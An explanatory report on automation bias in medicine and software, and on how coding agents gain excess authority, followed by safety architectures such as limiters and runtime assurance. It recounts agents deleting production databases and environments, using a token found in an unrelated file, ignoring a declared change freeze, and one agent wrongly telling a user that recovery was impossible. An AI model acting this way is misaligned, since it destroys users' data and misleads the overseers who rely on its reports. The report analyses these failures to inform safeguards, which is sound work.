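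Still, removing the approval step reduces supervision of actions that nobody can reverse, however closely the user watches afterwards. A user can interrupt an agent that is spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but probably not one that deletes a database in a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons mostly concern the quality and speed of the work, and even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns.

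The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, so those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the beginning. They don't measure what share of the agent's errors people caught. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they checked less carefully or because there were fewer mistakes to correct.

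Outside Claude Code, among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have run more controlled experiments, using cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

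*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

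The drop in scores compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of it may come from right advice raising the higher scores. The researchers also invented the suggestions, made far more of them wrong than a system in clinical use would, and put no patient at risk. The experiment still shows that automation bias can be strong after only ten correct suggestions, too soon for anyone to have lost a skill.

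People can also miss a problem because the AI doesn't flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But this kind of omission error might explain why drivers with a steering aid were less likely to brake in the lane-keeping experiment.

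Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

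Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The advice was optional, but about 70% chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Flawed advice affected these doctors even though they had taken the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

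Other findings suggest the problem is less specific to AI, or smaller. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. People may simply tend to follow confident advice. *Black Box Warning* cites another study, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That is an effective authority of about 0.25, far below the 0.86 in the planted-command experiment, but it still led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases.

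*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial that found no sign of doctors copying their software. A program trained to tell the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's material from those of other doctors did little better than chance. The two groups also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about everyday influence, but the trial did not test effective authority, because if the chatbot was usually right, its material would often have matched what the doctors would have written anyway.

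### Whether people lose skill after using AI

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to detect adenomas. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

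The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the fall is harder to dismiss because the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

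Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. In neither group was the difference between the first and last phases statistically significant.

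The Norwegian study was large enough to be informative. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), a range that excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian one could have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed few examinations in the last phase.

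Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If detection recovers once doctors stop using AI, the cause looks more like complacency than lost skill.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though the hospital used AI in the other rooms throughout. But doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI causes lasting deskilling. The evidence for automation bias is much stronger because several experiments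 controlled which advice was wrong.

### Interface changes that have helped

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the clearest successful test of an interface change. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

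Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also shifts some authority to the three models behind it. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. The traffic light's value depends on how independent the errors are, as with the plant's protection layers.

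Explanations are a less certain remedy. Sánchez warns that explanations a system produces after its decision can increase trust without helping people tell good advice from bad. Reducing the burden on reviewers has better support in principle, since *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. The article also says that various measures can reduce the bias but none can reliably remove it.

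For software agents, that suggests asking fewer questions and describing an action's likely effect as well as displaying the command. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it is not a controlled test of either change. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing most prompts with a classifier improved the catch rate by taking decisions away from the reviewer rather than improving the reviewer's judgment.

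Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. Those testers saw the dangerous command among a stream of routine prompts. Someone who reviews three important changes a week has more time and more reason to read each one, but the experiment did not test whether that is enough to make them notice a dangerous one.

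## How software agents inherit, find and keep access

The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands planted in it, so the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what its access allows. Agents often have more access than their task needs, sometimes without anyone having decided to grant it.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, that proves who is making a request. A token is a credential, usually a long string of characters, that a program sends with each request. It works for whoever holds it, so if an engineer saves a token in a file, any program that later reads the file can use it too. A role is a named set of permissions that an organisation gives to people or programs.

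Each token has a scope, the set of things it can reach. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers three main types of token, according to Railway's *Public API*. An account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment in one project. An environment is a separate copy of a system, such as production, which serves real customers, or staging, where engineers try out changes.

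Software businesses, like industrial plants, have safety functions. Backups limit the harm when someone deletes data. A change freeze, a period when nobody may alter a live system, prevents mistakes when they would do serious harm. A two-person sign-off gives someone other than the author a chance to catch an error. A coding agent is rarely responsible for running these safeguards, but they are adjacent to its work because the credentials it uses for its own task often give it access to them too.

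An agent's access can outgrow its task in four ways:

- It inherits the rights of the person who runs it.
- It finds a credential that someone made for another purpose.
- It holds a token that can do more than its label suggests.
- It keeps access after the need for it has ended.

Privilege creep happens when an agent keeps access after it no longer needs it. Suppose an engineer gives an agent an eight-hour token to correct one record in a production database, and the correction takes five minutes, about 1% of that time. For the rest of the eight hours, a misunderstanding about another task could lead the agent to act on the live data.

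*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could still return stored content, including keys and tokens, from more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Access that outlasts its purpose can therefore expose credentials for other systems.

### Inherited permissions at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed in one of the two mainland China regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Customers use the service to track their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives the approximate date as 15 December.

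Four people familiar with an AWS outage described it to the Financial Times, and The Decoder summarises their account in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the customer-facing system. The agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

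Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

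Both accounts describe the access as too broad, but they differ on whether it mattered that an AI was using it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, and it says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. But even at the same error rate, agents would make many more mistakes if they made many more changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 is a destructive mistake. An engineer who makes 50 changes a month would make such a mistake about once in 17 years, while an agent that makes 5,000 a month would make one about every two months. Excess permissions that caused little trouble when people used them could therefore become a serious weakness when agents do.

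It is also unclear how the agent got past the second approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes Kiro as inheriting the engineer's place in the approval process. The press account supports a simpler reading, that the engineer could make changes without a second approval and so the agent could too. In both versions, a program received permissions that AWS had given to a person, and a safeguard against destructive changes was missing. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this would have been a weak substitute because people often approve such prompts out of habit.

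AWS employees also described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a later series of outages, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders cannot settle either dispute without the full internal reviews.

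### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on Saturday 25 April. He wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, which was Friday 24 April.

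The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. To do so, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses, but it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the volume that held the production database.

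Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account scope, the broadest available. Crane had complained that Railway did not offer narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

Railway's tokens differ in where they work, and a project token for staging could not have reached production. But Railway's documentation does not describe a token that can only manage web addresses. With a project token for production, the agent might still have been able to delete the volume.

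Crane at first believed the backups were gone too. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest other copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. As with protection layers in a chemical plant, the protection each backup gave depended on its independence. The copy inside the volume gave little protection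 against losing the volume, but the copy at the other site survived.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but this safeguard did not cover deletions made through its API, the interface through which software sends it commands. This was documented behaviour, and a Railway employee explained it in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

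Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. The company also delayed the deletion of backups. An agent with a broad token can still request a deletion, but people have two days to notice and reverse it. The delay does not narrow the token's permissions or protect against other harmful actions, such as copying private data.

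Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards and may just produce a plausible story. The more useful evidence is that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands and it ran one anyway.

### A change freeze that nothing enforced

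The same weakness caused an earlier incident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the chief executive of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to alter nothing, but it deleted his production database.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation. The agent still had permission to change the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes such a prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others". To enforce a freeze technically, an administrator would remove the agent's write permission, and the database would then reject any change the agent attempted.

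The difference grows with the length of the task. If each action had a 0.1% chance of breaking the freeze, independently of the others, then over 2,000 actions:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Real actions are not independent, and most would never involve the database. Even so, an agent that nearly always follows instructions may break an important one during a long job.

The agent also nearly undermined a second safety function, data recovery. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the database to an earlier state, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. The agent did not need any permission for this, because its effective authority over the recovery depended on whether Lemkin trusted its answer.

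Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code. Tom's Hardware reports that he also promised to enforce code freezes. The most important change was separating the development database from the production one. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this separation as a test release at the time. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses its own production database. This protects live data better than a clearer instruction would, because a mistaken command now reaches only test data by default.

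### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Narrower permissions would have helped in all three cases, but they do not prevent semantic privilege escalation, in which the agent has permission for each call but not for the calls' combined effect. Every access check works as its designers intended, whereas in ordinary privilege escalation an intruder gains rights that the system should have refused, for example by exploiting a software flaw.

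Imagine a company that backs up its customer database every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. Company rules require two people to approve any permanent deletion of customer records. The company asks an agent to reduce storage costs and allows it to change storage settings, run the clean-up job and remove unused tables. The agent makes three calls:

1. It shortens the time the company keeps backups from 30 days to one. This deletes nothing, and anyone can change the setting back.
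2. It runs the clean-up job, which deletes backups older than the limit. The job normally removes one backup a night, but this time it removes 29.
3. It removes a table of former customers' records that no program has used for a year. This is normally a low-risk step, because staff have 30 days to restore the table from a backup.

The next night's backup omits the table, and the clean-up job then deletes the last backup that contains it. The records are now permanently lost, and no second person has approved any of the steps. A check on each call would have allowed all three, because none of them permanently deleted customer records by itself.

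Checking every possible combination of calls in advance is rarely practical. An agent with 20 permitted calls can make 8,000 (20³) different chains of three, and 3.2 million chains of five. Checking the result that matters is easier. For example, before removing the table, the system could confirm that a copy will still exist in a month. But someone has to think of that condition first, as with the unwritten limits in the cooling trials.

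*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* treats such combinations as attacks, but the storage example involves only a reasonable request to save money. There is still little evidence that such chains cause accidents. None of the three incidents clearly involved one, and the PocketOS incident took only a single call.

### The record of 695 incidents

Individual cases cannot show how common these problems are. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on two public collections of AI incidents with 3,754 records between them. The researchers searched for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the linked news reports and kept 695, excluding 255 because, for example, the system was not an agent or had caused no harm.

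They sorted these incidents into 12 types of failure, allowing an incident to have more than one type. They also classified incidents by the agent's autonomy, which was low if a person took part in each step and high if the agent took the lead while a person delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

The 44 cases of overextended authority include both levels of autonomy:

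| Autonomy | All incidents | Overextended authority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 453 | 16 | 3.5% |
| High | 242 | 28 | 11.6% |
| Total | 695 | 44 | 6.3% |

In the low-autonomy cases, the agent mostly disclosed information that the permission no longer covered, as Copilot did, while in the high-autonomy cases it was more likely to take an action, as Kiro did.

The share is about three times as high at high autonomy, but this does not show that autonomy triples the risk. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the products, how people use them and what journalists cover may all have changed. The researchers draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, so the figures cannot give a failure rate.

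The figure of 44 is not a count of authority creep either. The paper uses Kiro to illustrate overextended authority, PocketOS to illustrate a failure that left no time to intervene, and Replit to illustrate insufficient control. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of all those that qualified. But none of the 23 needed a new type of failure, so the categories seem more reliable than the totals.

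Press reports also over-represent severe failures, consumer products and events covered in English, and they rarely include mistakes that a company catches internally. Errors in early reports can persist in later accounts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss", although Railway had restored the data the day before. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* similarly presents the employees' account of the Kiro outage as fact, including the second outage that Amazon denies.

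The two collections also omit much of what an investigator of authority creep would need to know, including how autonomous the agent was, whether anyone had to approve its actions, and whether anyone could undo the result.

### AI in the development of safety-critical software

Incident records also reveal little about organisations that limit an agent's authority before anything goes wrong. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about how they use AI to develop software. Six worked in safety-critical or regulated fields, including telecoms, defence, driver assistance and underwater vehicles. The researchers describe five levels of authority:

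| Level | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Help with local tasks under direct human control |
| 2. Workflow-bounded | Work within a defined process, such as automated building and testing |
| 3. Component-bounded | Act within one part of the system, with clear boundaries |
| 4. System-bounded | Take part in work on the whole system, within set limits |
| 5. Cross-system | Act across several systems or organisations |

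The safety-critical organisations deliberately kept AI's authority low, and several used it only to complete code within components that people had defined. The researchers placed a driver-assistance developer at level 2. That developer gave AI little authority over the design of the whole system, more over building components, and a growing role in reorganising code inside small modules. No participant described their organisation as operating at level 5. Business software companies gave AI much more freedom in development, though usually not in the finished product.

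Safety-critical systems must fail very rarely, which is one reason for caution. The driver-assistance architect was working towards a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. A developer would need about 300 million hours of failure-free operation, or some 34,000 years for a single car, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target. Developers therefore also rely on evidence about how they designed and checked the software, and code that nobody fully understands weakens that evidence. The architect said of AI in his field that "we don't have trustworthiness at all, actually", except for very limited uses.

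AI can also gain influence over a safety function by writing the tests for it. If the same model writes the braking code and its tests, one misunderstanding of the requirements can produce both a fault and a test that misses it. A telecoms architect in the study recommended using separate AI systems for the two jobs, just as companies avoid relying on programmers to test their own work. However, separate models may still share training data and make similar mistakes.

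Bosch and colleagues propose that an AI's authority should match an organisation's ability to test it, contain it, supervise it and control its data. Too much authority creates risk, and too many safeguards on a minor tool create needless work. The hypothesis is sensible, but the study does not test it. The interviewees were not a representative sample, each described their own organisation, and the researchers partly inferred the highest levels from what interviewees hoped to do.

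An engineering consultant in the study gave an example of authority growing faster than assurance. Engineers extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its kill switch stopped it. The consultant blamed the decision to skip the tests and did not conclude that the vehicle should have less autonomy.

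## Architectures that limit what an AI component can command

The underwater vehicle's kill switch limited the consequences without correcting the software. Engineers of physical systems have four methods of doing this that are more elaborate: hard limits at the actuator, partitioning, separate safety channels and runtime assurance. Much of the experience with these methods comes from conventional software or human pilots, not AI.

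### Hard limits at the actuator

A limiter sits between a controller and an actuator and restricts what passes through. A range limit sets the smallest and largest allowed command, and a rate limit sets how fast the command may change. If the previous command was u₀, a new command u sent Δt seconds later must satisfy both conditions:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

|u − u₀| ≤ rΔt

Here r is the largest allowed change per second. The limiter replaces any other command with the nearest allowed one.

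Even tight limits on what an AI component can command may only give a person time to intervene. Suppose a steering aid can turn a car's front wheels by at most half a degree at motorway speed, and no faster than a quarter of a degree per second. If a faulty model suddenly commands ten degrees, the wheels take two seconds to reach half a degree, which gives the driver some time to take over. But at 30 m/s (67 mph), a typical car would by then have drifted nearly two metres sideways, about half the width of a lane.

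A limiter prevents much of the authority creep that updates could cause, because a retrained model stays within the same limits, provided the update cannot change the limiter too. It also limits any new software that someone connects upstream. It does little to prevent habitual reliance, since drivers can come to depend on a steering aid even if it never exceeds its limits. It also cannot make a controller act, so a cap on braking does not help when the software fails to brake.

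A limit on a component's commands must apply to the right quantity. MCAS had a limit on each activation, but the movements from repeated activations could add up, and the redesign had to ensure that pilots could still control the aircraft with the elevator. A limit can also block a necessary action, as Uber's restrictions on braking did in Tempe.

A command within its limits can still produce a result outside them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a limiter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. With the load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) restricted to between 0.2 and 4 g, a pilot pulled hard on the stick. The commands stayed within the range, but the measured load factor overshot it by fractions of a g because the actuators' behavior was more complicated than in the simple model. A tighter limit on the command would have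 left room for the overshoot.

Some designs have no obvious place for a limiter. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international guidance document on AI and functional safety. The document describes an AI system as a model that supplies knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that uses that knowledge, for example to make a prediction. NASA's NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter, did not fit this description, because its controller included a neural network and sent commands to the actuators. Ladkin acknowledges that the document gives prediction only as an example. Still, engineers cannot assume that a system will have a conventional program between the model and the hardware unless they include one in the design.

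### Partitioning and freedom from interference

Two programs on the same computer can affect each other without exchanging commands. A faulty AI program might overwrite memory that the brake software uses, take so much processing time that the brake software runs late, or flood a shared network with messages. Partitioning is meant to prevent this, a goal that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, calls "freedom from interference".

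Each kind of interference needs its own barrier. For memory, the processor checks every access and blocks a program from writing outside its own region. For timing, a scheduler gives each program a fixed slot. In a 20-millisecond cycle, for example, the brake software might get the first 4 milliseconds and the AI up to 12. If the AI has not finished when its slot ends, the scheduler suspends it so that the next brake calculation starts on time. For messages, the receiver accepts only listed types from listed senders and checks each message's age, its place in the sequence and whether it shows signs of corruption.

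Timing is the hardest property to guarantee on modern chips. Programs on separate processor cores often share memory, and a large neural network moves a lot of data, so it can slow down programs on other cores even when it stays within its own time slot. Engineers therefore need to measure the brake software's worst delay with the AI running at full load, and measure it again when a larger model replaces the first.

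Partitioning stops a component from gaining unintended influence through shared hardware, but it does not restrict the influence that engineers gave it on purpose. A plant optimiser could run in a perfect partition and still send a dangerous setpoint, because a well-formed message passes the partition's checks even if the value in it is wrong.

Partitioning does not prevent authority creep that arises from habit, and it only partly helps with updates. Engineers can retest one partition instead of the whole computer, but this is safe only if the new version's messages still mean the same thing. For example, retraining a perception model can shift its confidence levels and change when the emergency brakes act, even though nothing has breached the partition.

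### A separate safety channel

A separate safety channel has its own sensors, logic and path to the actuator. The usual example is a chemical plant's shutdown system. No command from an optimiser can prevent the shutdown, so this design protects against a failure to act as well as a wrong action.

The separate channel strongly protects against authority creep through integration, provided nobody connects the AI to the channel or switches the channel off. Volvo's emergency braking was largely a separate channel until Uber disabled it. Updating the AI cannot change the channel's logic, though it can increase how often the channel has to act. The channel also keeps working when people stop paying attention, but they may neglect to test it.

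Adding a second channel usually increases false alarms. Suppose each of two braking channels misses 1 hazard in 100 and brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours. If either can apply the brakes and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 hazard in 10,000, but the car will brake needlessly about once in 5,000 hours. A common cause, such as fog that blinds both sensors, can remove most of the benefit, as it did in the plant calculation, while the extra false alarms remain.

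The benefit also shrinks if the safety channel itself depends on machine learning. The National Academies give the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It may need computer vision to detect fog or rain, and computer vision makes mistakes too. A deeper problem is that engineers can test detectors for unfamiliar objects only on examples they already know about, and they cannot check before deployment whether those examples are typical of what the car will meet. A channel that measures something simpler, such as distance or pressure, is easier to test.

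### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance predicts whether the system could still recover, and overrides the main controller before recovery becomes impossible. Many other safety channels act at a fixed threshold.

The idea grew out of work on changing software safely. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) sought designs that would stay dependable as they changed. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, according to Crenshaw (2008). Engineers call this the Simplex architecture.

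For example, a program can sort a list with a fast but unproven method, check the result, and fall back on a slower method that has been proven correct if the result is wrong. A physical system cannot undo a bad result and start again, so it has to check before it acts.

Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. Let R be the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system in S from then on. A car five metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is still in S but no longer in R.

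If the current state is x, the complex controller's command is u and the disturbance, such as a gust of wind, is w, then the next state is f(x, u, w). The complex controller keeps command only while:

f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every disturbance w that the designers allow for

If the complex controller's command fails the test, the backup takes over. A system that starts in R, the set of recoverable states, then stays in R, because each step either passes the test or uses the backup, which keeps the system recoverable. This argument holds whether the complex controller is a person, a conventional program or a neural network, so the design appeals to engineers who cannot verify a learned controller directly.

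Runtime assurance limits which states the system can reach, whereas a limiter restricts only the command. It prevents most authority creep through updates, because the monitor applies the same test to every new version of the controller. It also covers new integrations if all their commands pass through the monitor. It may not prevent creep through habit, because people may take more risks when they know a backup exists.

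### A worked example with brakes

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. To be recoverable, the car needs a gap of at least:

gap = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

gap = 20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 7) = 4 + 28.6 = 32.6 m

The monitor tests the state the car would be in at the next check, so its decision depends on the command. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the gap is now 35 m. If the complex controller holds the car's speed, the gap at the next check will be 33.0 m, which is enough, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s², the car will be travelling at 20.3 m/s and will need a gap of 33.5 m, but the gap will be slightly less than 33.0 m, so the monitor rejects the command.

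The guarantee is only as good as the numbers behind it. If the monitor shares a range sensor that reads 10% too far, it measures 32.6 m when the true gap is 29.6 m. The car travels 4 m during the delay, which leaves 25.6 m for braking:

impact speed = √(20² − 2 × 7 × 25.6) ≈ 6.4 m/s

The table compares this error with two others, each on its own. For simplicity, the car holds its speed until the gap reaches the limit.

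| Error | True gap when the backup takes over | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 m | 0 |
| Range sensor reads 10% too far | 29.6 m | 6.4 m/s (14 mph) |
| Monitor runs 0.3 s late | 26.6 m | 9.2 m/s (21 mph) |
| Wet road allows only 5 m/s² | 32.6 m | 10.7 m/s (24 mph) |

A second, accurate range sensor would solve the first problem if the monitor used the shorter of the two readings. Partitioning should prevent the second. The third is an error in the monitor's model of the world, and extra range sensors would not reveal it. The designers could assume a wet road at all times, but the required gap would then be 44 m, and the monitor would often brake unnecessarily on dry roads.

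Emergency braking in ordinary cars applies only part of this rule. A runtime-assurance monitor has to act while the car can still stop. Ford's system in the BlueCruise crashes could brake only once it had detected an obstacle with high confidence, which could be too late at motorway speeds in the dark.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters. Its conventional software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it overrides the human pilot at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control. Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

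Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the system was recovering the aircraft. The count comes from a company that helped develop the system, but that student would almost certainly have crashed without it.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as minimum figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on two types of jet.

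A version for light aircraft shows how much harder it is to avoid false interventions. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) tested NASA software, also conventional, that they had tuned for a small Cessna. It had an overall protection rate of 98.45% in more than 60,000 simulated situations. They then ran it on records of more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of them, mostly near airports, where aircraft fly low on purpose.

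The true rate of false interventions may be somewhat lower, because the researchers had to estimate how the aircraft was banking from records of position and speed taken about once a second, and at least one false activation came from a wrong altitude in the data. Even so, few pilots would accept a system that interfered on anything like a third of their flights.

### Runtime assurance with blended control

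A sudden takeover is disruptive, so some newer systems blend the two sets of commands. Singletary and colleagues used this approach for altitude limits and for a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. At each moment, their software simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculates a safety margin h:

h = the smaller of (a) the smallest margin to any limit during the simulated manoeuvre and (b) how far inside a known safe set the aircraft is at the end

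If h is zero or more, the aircraft can recover without breaking a limit. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how late the backup gains influence. With a large margin, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

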